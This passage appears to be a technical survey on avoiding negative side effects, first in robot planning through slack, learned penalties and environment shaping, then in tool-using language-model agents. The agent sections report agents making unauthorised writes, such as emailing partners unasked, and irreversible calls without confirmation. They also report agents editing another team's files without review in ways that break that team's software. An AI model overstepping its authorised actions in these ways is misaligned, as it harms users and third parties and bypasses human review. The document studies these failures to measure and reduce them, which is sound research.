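A larger allowance for each decision doesn't solve the problem. An allowance of about 1.23 permits the detour, but it also lets the robot step away from the goal in any state at least 9 moves from it, so the robot could wander forever without delivering the box. If the allowance is the whole 2.22, the rule permits every move in the room. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee and say it can be relaxed in practice, but for this rug, any allowance large enough to permit the detour also permits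 endless wandering.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the per-decision rule and calculate the minimum slack, yet their robots avoided much of the damage. Their program may apply the slack more loosely than the formula does, or some of their rooms may have had damage-free routes as short as the direct ones. Anyone building on their method should check which rule the planner enforces.

Miura and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind the 2015 rule, say that the rule restricts the robot too much and can give results arbitrarily worse than the best policy. They instead apply the slack once, to the total task cost from the starting state. They use a linear program whose variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. The first run finds the lowest task cost, and the second minimises the damage while keeping the task cost within that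 minimum plus the slack. This allows the detour, though a designer should add a small margin to the limit so that rounding errors don't exclude a route that uses exactly all the slack.

Miura and colleagues also drop the discount and treat the task as a *stochastic shortest path* problem (the "SSP" of their title), in which costs add up until the robot reaches a goal. This makes the slack easier to interpret. With a discount of 0.95, pushing the box about forever costs 20 and a 43-move delivery costs about 17.8, so a slack of 2.22 allows the robot to leave any task of 43 moves or more unfinished. Without the discount, a slack of 4 allows four extra moves in a room of any size. They prove that an optimal policy that reaches the goal exists if some policy always reaches it and every policy that might not has an infinite task cost. The second condition holds when each move costs 1.

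Such a policy may have to choose its route at random. If the user allows a slack of 2 moves, the best policy goes around the rug on half of its runs, because the *average* delay is then 2. In the room with the mat, a slack of 4 lets the robot take the clean route two times in three and the direct route otherwise. This causes an average of 10 points of damage, compared with 15 for the route over the mat. Whether the lower average is better depends on the kind of damage. If one crossing permanently ruins the rug, a robot that goes around it half the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of leaving it clean after ten deliveries.

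Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is hard in general, but in a small room with predictable moves, the designer can add the remaining slack to the state. Each step away from the goal uses 2 of the 4 moves of slack, so the remaining slack can only be 4, 2 or 0, and 90 cells become 270 states. This keeps every run within the slack, rather than only the average run.

For larger problems, Miura and colleagues use a search that examines only the states that promising plans reach. In one group of simulated rescue tasks with about 88 million states, an ordinary linear program solved none of the 30 instances within an hour, while their best variant solved 28. They also compared their plans with the per-decision rule's, setting the rule's allowance for each decision equal to the whole slack. As the slack changed, the trade-offs in the per-decision plans changed abruptly, while those in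 their own plans usually changed smoothly. On one simulated racetrack, the per-decision rule gave up no time to improve the other objectives, though the two methods' results on those objectives differed little.

### When the demonstrated way is too slow

Suppose furniture blocks the 14-move route, so the shortest clean route takes 18 moves, and the user allows a slack of 4. People in the recordings take the 18-move route. The robot correctly learns that pushing a box over the rug is bad and that the recorded route is acceptable. But that route's delay of 8 moves exceeds the slack, so the robot crosses the rug, as it would have without the recordings.

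The per-decision rule causes this failure even when the demonstrator is fast. At (2,1), the rule allows only the move east, which the comparison has just marked as harmful.

More recordings would only confirm what the robot has already learned. A designer should instead compare the length of each recording with that of the best plan for the task. If most recordings exceed the slack, people are either inefficient or willing to spend more time than the slack allows. The slack algorithm can distinguish these cases. In the room without furniture it returns 4 moves (without the discount), so a demonstrator who takes 18 moves is inefficient and the robot can take the 14-move route. With the furniture it returns 8, and the robot should report this to the user before its first delivery so that she can raise the slack, accept the dirt, or move the furniture.

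### Side effects that no route avoids

When the algorithm finds no clean route, Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user choose the slack. In their 2022 experiments on unavoidable side effects, they set it to 15 per cent of the cost of the task, because the algorithm had usually returned a smaller slack in rooms where a clean route existed. This rule of thumb would be too strict for the original rug, because it would allow only 2 extra moves and the detour adds 4, or 28 per cent.

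Slack is useful only if some routes do less damage than others. If one kind of carpet covers the whole floor and each push does the same damage, the shortest route is the least harmful, and the robot gains nothing by replanning. If a strip of cheap carpet runs along one wall, a robot with enough slack and an accurate penalty can take that route instead. Demo-action mismatch alone can't supply an accurate penalty, because it doesn't measure how severe the damage is.

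### Harm that depends on a whole sequence

Penalizing each action separately works only if the damage it does doesn't depend on earlier actions. Suppose the rug tolerates two pushes in one delivery, but a third leaves a permanent track. If each push has a penalty of 10, the robot loses 20 points for two harmless pushes, and if the penalty is zero, it has no reason to avoid the third. No fixed penalty per push is right, because the robot's state doesn't record how many pushes came before.

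Tracking everything the robot has done would mean distinguishing 268 million possible sequences after 14 moves, with four choices for each move. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues keep only a short summary, using a *finite-state controller*. This is a small machine that moves between a few nodes according to simple observations such as "pushed onto the rug" and "reached the goal". For the rug, it needs one node each for zero, one, two, and three or more pushes, plus one for the end of the delivery. At the end, the controller classifies the whole run as, for example, having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.

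In the paper's example, a car drives through puddles. Driving fast through empty puddles for more than a quarter of the journey is a mild side effect, while splashing pedestrians is a severe one.

The planner then treats the robot's state $s$ and the controller's node $u$ as one combined state:

$$P(u', s' \mid u, s, a) = T(s,a,s')\; \kappa\big(u' \mid u, L(s,a,s')\big)$$

Here $L$ maps each step to simple observations, and $\kappa$ gives the probability that the controller moves from $u$ to $u'$. While a delivery is under way, the 90 cells and four counting nodes form 360 combined states. The harm now depends only on the current combined state and the next action, so standard planning methods work again.

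Srivastava and colleagues allow a fixed slack in task reward and place a hard constraint on how often each category of side effect may occur. These two limits can conflict. With a slack of 2 and a limit of zero on tracks, the robot in the original room has no permitted policy. The frequency of side effects is also discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a side effect that occurs only at the end of a 14-move run counts about half, so a limit of 0.1 allows it in about one run in five.

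The controller learns its transitions by expectation maximisation, from runs that someone has labelled by category of harm. Careful demonstrations can't show whether the track appears after the third push or the fifth. Srivastava and colleagues got their examples of harm from an agent that mostly followed its primary policy and sometimes acted at random. On two simulated tasks, their method outperformed the one that assigns a penalty to each action.

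Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, also learn from labelled runs, but plan with a Lagrange multiplier. This is in effect a weighted sum whose weight automatically rises while the plan violates the safety limit and falls when the plan is within it. The designer chooses the limit instead of the weight. Low et al. report that the method satisfies complex safety limits in both discrete and continuous tasks.

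### Changing the room instead of the policy

If every permitted route causes side effects, a person can still rearrange the room, an approach called environment shaping. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of Amazon, which covered skylights and moved air-conditioning units so that its warehouse robots would work better. The paper applies the same idea to reducing side effects.

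If the person estimates that the robot's sample routes do more damage than she tolerates, she chooses the change with the highest value of

$$\text{reduction in damage} - \text{cost of the change}$$

Rolling up the rug before each delivery prevents 30 points of damage. If this takes 5 points of effort, its value is 25 points per delivery. Turning the rug sideways and leaving it against the north wall might take 20 points of effort. Spread over 50 deliveries, that is 0.4 points each, for a value of 29.6. The rug then covers columns 3 to 7 and rows 2 to 4, and the robot can push the box along its old 10-move route without touching the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change *policy-preserving*. It needs no slack, and it would work even for a robot whose state doesn't include the type of surface.

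Other changes alter the robot's route, so it has to plan again after each one. The slack limits how much longer the new route may be than the best route in the original room. If the robot can't reach the goal within the slack, the person undoes the change and tries another. She keeps the arrangement with the least damage, so the result is never worse than the original room if her estimates are right. The damage may still exceed her tolerance if no available change is good enough or worth making.

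Her estimates depend on which routes the robot has shown her. Suppose she turns the rug but leaves it one row lower, in rows 1 to 3. A planner that goes east first pushes the box along row 0 and misses the rug. An equally good planner that moves to the goal's row first pushes the box along row 1, over five cells of rug, two more than before. An arrangement is *robust* if every route within the slack keeps the damage within her tolerance. With a slack of zero, only the position against the wall is robust, because every shortest route stays in rows 0 and 1.

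## Testing whether the side effects have gone

A robot that now goes around the rug may still knock over the lamp, or make long detours where it couldn't damage the floor anyway. To check for both problems, a tester can give the same tasks to three robots with the same slack. One follows the primary policy, one has learned its penalty from demonstrations, and one has the true penalty for every action.

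### A scorecard for three robots

Suppose the trained robot avoids rugs but still raises a false alarm about pushing the box east from (6,3). It has no data about the lamp by the south wall, and knocking the lamp over does 50 points of damage. With a slack of 8, the robots would score as follows.

| Task | Primary policy | Trained robot | Robot with true penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 10 moves, 30 damage | 14 moves, 0 damage | 14 moves, 0 damage |
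| Along row 3, over bare floor | 7 moves, 0 damage | 9 moves, 0 damage | 7 moves, 0 damage |
| Along row −1 | 9 moves, 30 damage | 13 moves, 50 damage | 17 moves, 0 damage |

The original task only repeats what people demonstrated. On row 3 there is nothing to damage, so the false alarm adds two unnecessary moves. On row −1, the trained robot does more damage than the primary policy.

If $D$ is the damage done on a task, the share of preventable damage that training removed is

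$$\frac{D_{\text{primary}} - D_{\text{trained}}}{D_{\text{primary}} - D_{\text{true}}}$$

This is 100 per cent on the original task and −67 per cent on row −1. Adding up the damage from all three tasks before calculating the percentage gives 17 per cent, which hides both the success and the failure.

All three robots need the same slack. With a slack of 2 and a single fixed route, even the robot with the true penalties crosses the rug on the original task. A trained robot that also crosses it may therefore have learned the penalty perfectly.

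No agent should do less damage than one given the true penalties, but another agent can have a lower task cost. In the Atari game *Freeway*, where each collision sends a chicken back, Anand and Saisubramanian report a cost of 61,661 for an agent that learned nothing, 3,760 for one with the true penalties, and 1,727 for one using adaptive feedback selection. The standard error was zero for all three. Moves in their version of the game are deterministic, so repeating a run adds little information. To learn how a robot will do elsewhere, a tester has to change the room. If the robot does no damage in five rooms, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it would do damage in fewer than 45 per cent of such rooms. Getting this figure below 5 per cent takes 59 rooms without damage.

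The household should decide beforehand how much damage is acceptable. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey on a household robot, about 77 per cent of respondents were willing to tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety.

### The box-pushing and driving experiments

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues compared demo-action mismatch with other kinds of feedback on two simulated tasks. Each task had five layouts on a grid of 15 by 15 cells.

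In box-pushing, each action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one surface did severe damage (a penalty of 10), and pushing it over another did mild damage (a penalty of 5). The layouts differed in where the box started and where the vulnerable surfaces were. The model's two features for predicting the penalty were the type of surface and whether the agent was pushing the box.

In the driving task, a car could move slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle had a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The car could always avoid splashing by slowing down. The model's features were speed, puddle and pedestrian.

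The researchers averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution, with budgets of up to 7,000 queries for human feedback. They compared each agent with one that followed its primary policy, one that had a perfect model of side effects, and one that used a weighted sum adapted from relative reachability. They tested unavoidable side effects only in box-pushing, using layouts where every route crossed a vulnerable surface.

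| Source of data | Avoidable side effects | Unavoidable side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | Much less damage after 500 samples | Similar |
| Strict approval, which rejects all harm | Much less damage after 500 samples | Worse, because mild and severe harm get the same label |
| Lenient approval, which rejects only severe harm | Less effective, because it gives no data on mild harm | Similar |
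| Corrections | Needed few samples | Similar |
| Demo-action mismatch | Better than no learning, but more data did not always help | Matched the other kinds of feedback |
| Exploration in a simulator | Learned in a reasonable number of episodes | Matched exact penalties for random actions |

According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, demo-action mismatch performed weakly when side effects were avoidable because of too few examples of harmful actions, gaps in coverage, a single level of severity, and demonstrated actions that exceeded the slack. The single level of severity probably mattered little here, because the slack was large enough to allow a route with no damage.

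The researchers don't explain why the method caught up when side effects were unavoidable. Perhaps a careful demonstrator crosses the less vulnerable surface, so the label is 0 where the agent would do the same and 10 where it would push the box onto the more vulnerable one. Comparing the agent's actions with the demonstrator's can therefore reveal which surface is worse, whereas strict approval rejects pushes onto either.

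### Where the data came from

For the driving task, the researchers mapped how often each kind of feedback sampled each part of the state space. Random queries and approval covered the most, and exploration covered the least, whether the agent acted randomly 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. This is probably because the exploring agent stayed near the route of its primary policy. Exploration still worked well, and the researchers suggest that the states near this route are often the ones that matter for the task.

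The small area that demonstrations cover is therefore only part of the problem. The exploring agents covered even less, but they tried harmful actions and received the exact penalty for each. A demonstrator visits the states on her own route, where the agent's usual action may be harmless. A designer collecting more recordings could ask her to start some from states that the primary policy reaches, such as the cell just west of the rug on row −1.

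### Missing features and reduced slack

The researchers then removed the features that caused the harm. This left the box-pushing model with one feature, whether the agent was pushing the box, and the driving model with only the speed. The agents did worse on both tasks.

Suppose a trip of 20 cells includes three puddles. Slowing down for all three adds 3 to the cost and prevents all splashing. A model based only on speed predicts the same penalty for driving fast in every cell, so with a slack of 3, the car slows down in three cells regardless of where the puddles are. If it picks the cells at random, it still drives fast through 2.55 puddles on average.

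The researchers also varied the slack between 40 and 100 per cent of the value their algorithm calculated. More slack generally meant less damage, and the task cost changed little. In the puddle example, 40 per cent of the slack lets the car slow down for only one of the three puddles. If one puddle has a pedestrian beside it, a car with the true penalties slows down there and causes 10 points of damage, while a car that learned the same penalty for all three may slow down at another and cause 15.

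A missing feature and a small slack can also occur together. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared environment shaping with an agent that learned from 500 approvals or rejections. In box-pushing, this agent failed to reduce the damage, which the researchers attribute to both its zero slack and its state, which did not record the surface. They would have had to fix one at a time to find out how much each contributed.

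### What these experiments leave open

The 2022 tests used programs instead of people, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that real people are slow to respond and make mistakes. The closest evidence for the same method with real people is the robot-arm study, in which demo-action mismatch alone did much worse than the full adaptive method.

The rooms were also small. With 225 cells, a box that the agent is or is not pushing, and four moves, there are 1,800 combinations of state and move, and the 500 samples equal more than a quarter of that number. The features made learning even easier. For box-pushing, one yes-or-no feature and three kinds of surface would allow only six combinations, and these completely determined the penalty. A designer who does not yet know what the robot might damage cannot choose features this well. The researchers also do not report separate results for rooms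 where the agent had not learned, and they do not count false alarms.

They set the penalty $k$ for each mismatch to the true maximum, which a designer would not normally know. This matters less for a planner that puts the task first. Every label from demo-action mismatch is either 0 or $k$, so doubling $k$ doubles all the predicted penalties and leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. The value matters more with a weighted sum, because the planner then trades damage against extra moves. Anand and Saisubramanian used weights of 1 and gave their learned model the test's own penalties for mild and severe harm, so their results depend more on having the right values.

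The slack is a more serious problem. If the researchers calculated it from the true side effects, as its definition requires, the agent received a hint, because a slack of exactly 4 moves means that a clean route exists and is 4 moves longer than the shortest one. A fairer test would calculate the slack from the learned penalty, or fix it in advance at, say, 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the task cost and report the damage at each level. For the original rug, only the 50 per cent level allows the detour.

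### A safety function taught by people

In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested learned safety limits on real robots. Their system, SECURE, learns the task by imitating people and separately learns which states to avoid. People show it safe states and "near-dangerous" ones, for instance by holding an arm at a distance from a stationary robot that they would consider dangerous. These examples cover states that a careful demonstration of the task would avoid.

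From them, a neural network learns a *control barrier function* $h$, which should be at least zero in safe states and negative in near-dangerous ones. In a safe state $s$, the robot may take an action that leads to $s'$ only if

$$\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha(h(s)) \geq 0$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If $\Delta t = 1$ and $\alpha(h) = h/2$, then $h$ can at most halve in one step. Starting from 8, it can fall to 4 and then to 2, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches danger. The robot samples several actions from its imitation policy, averages those that satisfy the condition, and carries out the average if that satisfies it too.

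The researchers compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and with a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, a car had to reach a target among 16 other moving cars. In another, a robot arm had to push a tall block without toppling it. In the kitchen task, a real robot arm cut tofu next to a person's arm.

| Task | Measure | Cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
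| Car | Success | 17.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Car | Dangerous runs | 65.7% | 75.4% | 4.2% |
| Block | Success | 22.7% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Block | Dangerous runs | 72.3% | 31.3% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Success | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Kitchen | Dangerous runs | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The kitchen results come from ten runs per method, after the researchers themselves had provided 450 safe and 450 near-dangerous states. The contrast in safety is large, but a method with no collisions in ten runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent. Yang and colleagues report a 12.5 per cent improvement in task completion, which is nine successes instead of eight.

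On a simple navigation problem with a known correct answer, the learned function marked 1.9 per cent of safe states as unsafe and 4.1 per cent of unsafe states as safe. Even with these low error rates, most alarms would be false if unsafe states were rare. If 100 states out of 10,000 were unsafe, for example, the function would flag about 96 of them along with about 188 safe ones. On the harder tasks, it wrongly flagged 39 per cent of safe states for the car and 11 per cent for the block. The car still reached its target about as often as with inverse reinforcement learning, so the false alarms apparently did little to hinder it.

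The data only partly support Yang and colleagues' claim that the method is robust to wrong labels. When they flipped 10 per cent of the labels in the block task, success fell from 99 to 78 per cent, and the block toppled in 17 per cent of runs instead of none. When they flipped half of the labels in the car task, the collision rate rose only from 3.3 to 5.3 per cent. If the flips were random, these labels contained no information about danger, so most of the safety benefit must have come from something else. Training with random labels is an easy control for any learned penalty, because a robot that does almost as well with them has learned little from the real ones.

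In the user study, twelve people taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. Yang and colleagues trained the policy and the safety function each on either one person's data or everyone's, giving four conditions. Safety ratings were highest, at 35.4 out of 42, when the policy used everyone's data and the safety function used the individual's. The other combinations scored between 31.3 and 35.3, and the differences were not statistically significant. One participant said of a safety function trained on everyone's data that "it felt like the robot was aiming the coffee cup to my face", while another found it overcautious. The robot had a safety function in all four conditions, so the ratings cannot show how much the function helped.

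### When more demonstrations do not help

A more recent experiment asked what kind of additional demonstration helps. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had twelve people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. It had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. Their model separates how much a person cares about a feature from how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating:

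$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory, $\theta_i$ is its importance and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the demonstrator gives it. If $\beta_i$ is zero, every value of $\theta_i$ fits the recordings equally well. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop and someone who forgot about it produce the same data.

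The robot can look for such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between recordings. If people always passed one cell from the rug but anywhere from one to five cells from the lamp, they were probably paying attention to the rug, and the robot should ask about the lamp. To make this comparison, a robot like the one in this report's example needs recordings of tasks that pass the lamp.

In the study, the robot started with demonstrations that neglected one feature, then asked for three more. When it gave no guidance, the learned reward worsened slightly, by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it first showed its current movement, the reward worsened by an average of 0.016. When it named the neglected feature, the reward improved by an average of 0.021.

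Part of this gain came from the learning algorithm, which gave the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could tell from real people's recordings which feature they had neglected. Participants who watched the robot's movement often misidentified the neglected feature, so having someone watch a single run is not a reliable way to diagnose a fault.

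Later updates can undo an improvement. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), twelve people corrected a robot in words over several stages. The new method maintained its performance after it had learned what the person wanted, while the rival methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Someone testing a household robot should therefore repeat the old tasks after every update. The researchers showed the movements in simulation because some of the rival methods moved the arm erratically. A tester can likewise preview each new route in simulation before trying it near the real rug.

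### Finding the cause of a failed test

Several faults can produce the same symptom, and a fix for one may not help with another, so each check below changes or inspects only one thing.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The robot still takes its old route over the rug | Too little slack, or no predicted penalty for the rug | Plan again with a very large slack. If the route changes, the slack was too small. |
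| More recordings do not reduce the damage | The recordings repeat one route, or the state lacks a feature | Count the samples of each effect. If the count has grown, look for conflicting labels in the same state, which suggest a missing feature. |
| The robot avoids harmless floor | Action-mismatch noise, or a feature that the floor shares with the hazard | Look for a mismatch label at that spot. If there is none, the model has generalised from a shared feature. |
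| The recorded room stays clean but a new one does not | A penalty tied to positions, or a hazard that no recording showed | Move the rug within the recorded room. If the robot now crosses it, the penalty is tied to positions. |
| The same action does damage only on some runs | A feature missing from the state, or chance | Photograph the room before each run and compare the runs with and without damage. |
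| The robot chooses severe damage over mild damage | One penalty for all mismatches, or too little slack for the milder route | Enter the true severities and plan again with the same slack. If the route changes, the labels were at fault. |
| The damage is gone but the task takes much longer | The real cost of avoiding damage, or false alarms | Compare the number of moves with that of a robot with the true penalties and the same slack. |
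| A new kind of damage appears after replanning | A route through states without data, or a wrong prediction despite data | Check whether any recording or answer covers the place where the damage occurred. |
| An old fault returns after an update | New labels that contradict old ones, or irrelevant new features | Retrain without the new labels, then separately without the new features. |

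## Applying the comparison to language-model agents that use tools

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it call *tools*, which are functions that do things like send an email, edit a file or cancel an order. The model writes a call, the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes the next call. The agent's state is the whole conversation so far, including the user's request and every call and result.

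Demo-action mismatch compares what a person and an agent do in the same state. The same state recurs often in a room with 90 cells, but an office assistant almost never sees the same text twice. If a task takes eight steps, and each step has three acceptable versions that differ in wording or in what the agent looks up first, there are 6,561 acceptable sequences, and a recording shows only one. An agent that chooses among the versions at random will differ from the recording at about five of the eight steps on average without doing any harm. Comparing texts would produce mostly action-mismatch noise.

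### Comparing what the calls change

Many of these false alarms disappear if the designer compares only the changes that the calls make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects in this way for a benchmark called SABench, which covers email, calendars and support tickets. A program reduces each successful write to the tool, the action, the object, the fields that changed and whether the write reached an outsider. If $W(\tau)$ is the set of writes in run $\tau$ and $A$ is the set that the user authorised, the side effects are the writes in the first set but not in the second:

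$$W(\tau) \setminus A$$

Suppose a user asks the agent to move a review meeting that includes external partners to 11 o'clock. The agent changes the time and also emails the partners. The user asked only for the time change, so the email is a side effect. Extra look-ups do not affect the result.

The benchmark's designers specified $A$ themselves. $A$ could instead contain the writes from a recording of a person, which would apply demo-action mismatch to changes instead of texts. The comparison would still be noisy. It would raise a false alarm if the person replied to an email and the agent sent the same answer as a new message. The recording also wouldn't show the person's reason if she didn't email the partners because she had just phoned them.

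A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 on learning the side effects of tool use from human demonstrations. *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation.

Task success rates can't fill this gap. Across 11 models and 201 tasks, agents in SABench met the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made unauthorised writes in 15.2 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6 and 88.1 per cent), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

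Among runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised write. This figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the agent should ask a question but the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. For clear requests alone, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

### Fine-tuning on expert trajectories

The usual way to train such an agent from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, as Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, explain. For an instruction $u$, an expert trajectory $e$ consists of actions $a_j$ and the tools' results $o_j$. The model $\pi_\theta$ gives it the probability

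$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise this probability. It scores the model only on the text of the expert's actions, since the agent never has to write the instruction or the tools' results. On a simulated shopping site, this training raised the average score of a small Llama 2 model from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100.

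As with robots, a cloned agent does not learn from the states its own actions produce. *SENTINEL* (2026) tries to correct this weakness by training tool-using agents on their own failures.

Cloning also treats all departures from the expert alike. If training raises the probability of the expert's next action from 60 to 95 per cent, the total probability of all other actions falls from 40 to 5 per cent. Those actions include both a harmless rewording and an email to the partners, and the training objective does not penalise the email more heavily.

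### Preferring the expert's run to the agent's own

Song and colleagues add a comparison with what the agent itself does. Their method, *exploration-based trajectory optimisation* (ETO), has four steps:

1. Clone the expert.
2. Let the cloned agent attempt every training task once.
3. Compare the task rewards of the agent's run and the expert's. If they differ, keep the two as a pair and prefer the one with the higher reward. If both complete the task, discard the pair.
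4. Train the agent on the pairs, then return to step 2 with the new agent.

The fourth step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). If $e_w$ is the preferred run, $e_l$ is the other one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the agent from before this step, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right)$$

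The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made a run. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the expert's run by 5 and lowers that of the failed run by 15. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled difference is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities fell by 5 and 25, so DPO can reduce the loss while making the expert's run less likely.

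The formula follows from the earlier result for an agent that pursues a reward while staying close to a base policy. Solving that result for the reward of a run gives

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u)$$

The term $Z(u)$ depends only on the task, so it cancels when one subtracts one run's reward from another's. The developer therefore does not have to train a separate reward model.

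ETO raised the shopping score from 63.1 to 67.4. On unfamiliar variations of simulated science experiments, the score rose from 53.0 to 65.0. A third round of exploration and training made the agents worse, probably because they overfitted to the fixed set of expert trajectories.

Like demo-action mismatch, ETO compares the expert's behaviour with the agent's and treats the agent's as suspect. However, ETO counts a difference as bad only when the task reward shows that the agent failed. If the agent moves the meeting and also emails the partners, both runs complete the task, so ETO discards the pair. Such cases are common. Judging from SABench's figures, about four in ten runs with an unauthorised write on clear requests also met the goal. Song and colleagues measured only task reward, so their results do not show whether ETO reduces side effects.

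ETO also evaluates whole runs, so if a failed run contains ten sensible calls and one bad one, the loss penalizes all eleven. Song and colleagues tried a version much closer to demo-action mismatch, in which the agent follows the expert up to some step and then chooses the next action itself. The shopping score fell to 8.3 with the same settings and was 62.8 with gentler ones, slightly below plain cloning. They suspect that the final reward is a poor measure of a single action.

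The largest difference is that DPO changes the policy directly, so it leaves no separate penalty function for a designer to inspect or correct. A designer can still calculate the ratio in the formula for any run, but that number mixes skill at the task with style and caution. If a user becomes more tolerant of emails to partners, there is no separate penalty to reduce, so the developer has to retrain the agent on new pairs.

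### Pairs that differ in one turn

*Small agents should know what their tools do* tests pairs that share the same text up to one turn, where one continuation is good and the other bad. This restores the comparison within a single state. The agent works in a simulated office with 18 tools. Each tool is declared to compute something, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or make an irreversible change. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it.

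A run is safe if the agent gets confirmation before every irreversible call, reads an item before changing it, and never repeats a write if doing so would duplicate its effect. A program checks these rules by replaying the calls.

A program also generated the good office runs, so they are not recordings of people. The bad turns fall into 19 classes:

- Five classes come from wasteful but successful runs. The program looks for calls that it can remove, merge or reorder without changing the final state.
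- Thirteen come from rules that turn a correct turn into a particular mistake, such as calling the wrong tool. Only three of these concern side effects, one for each safety rule.
- One consists of refusals to use a tool that is available.

A replay or a rule establishes what is wrong with each bad turn, whereas demo-action mismatch has to guess from the difference alone.

The main experiment fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on good runs, then continued training for 300 steps in four ways. The control received only more good runs. The other three also received 7,580 pairs. One used DPO, and the other two used methods that suppress the bad turn (unlikelihood training and negative preference optimisation). The table shows how the agents did in an online shop with 17 tools that never appeared in training. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the safety rules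 and changed nothing outside the goal.

| Training | Tasks completed | Irreversible calls without confirmation, in 547 tasks | Tasks with changes outside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Good runs | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
| Control | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 71.3% | 16 | 2.6% |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |

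The paper concludes that the bad examples added nothing to what the good ones taught. This holds for task success, which also fell by about 3 to 4 points on a harder set of office tasks. One reason is the agents learned some lessons too broadly. The bad turns included calls that handled items one at a time when a single call would do, and after unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to the shopping cart fell from 96 to 30 per cent.

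DPO did better on side effects, with the fewest unconfirmed calls and the fewest changes outside the goal. This may be partly because the agent did less, since an agent that completes fewer purchases has fewer chances to buy without asking. The counts also vary with the random seed. When the researchers repeated negative preference optimisation with a different seed, unconfirmed calls rose from 16 to 53, and they did not repeat DPO.

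### The confirmation habit did not transfer

Before fine-tuning, the model made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks of the kinds used in training. Fine-tuning on good runs reduced safety violations on these tasks to almost zero. In the shop, the same training raised the number of unconfirmed calls from 7 to 24. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39. The tendency to use fewer calls, however, did carry over to the new tools.

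According to the paper, the agents learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools because they never saw the tools' declared effects. The household robot had the same problem when it stored penalties by cell instead of by surface. The tool's name corresponds to the cell, and its declared effect corresponds to the surface.

The researchers tried to correct this by adding the effects to the tool descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office runs. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, and the reduction in safety violations was not statistically significant. Another set of examples, which taught the agent to decline when the available tools did not fit the request, raised the number to 64.

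Coverage was a problem even within the office. In some tasks, two contacts had the same first name, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Every version of the Qwen3-4B agent failed all of these tasks.

### What an explicit penalty costs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and state a penalty in its instructions. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested this in *The Helpful Agent Problem* with pairs of agents working on shared code. Each agent owned some files, and any change to another agent's file had to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often edited their own files on the other agent's behalf, which the researchers call a favour.

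In each task, the obvious edit broke an absent team's software, but a safe alternative existed. For example, an agent could raise a page-size limit for every service or add a separate limit for the service that needed it. The agents earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed. Under the penalty, they also lost 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, and received a running record of their losses.

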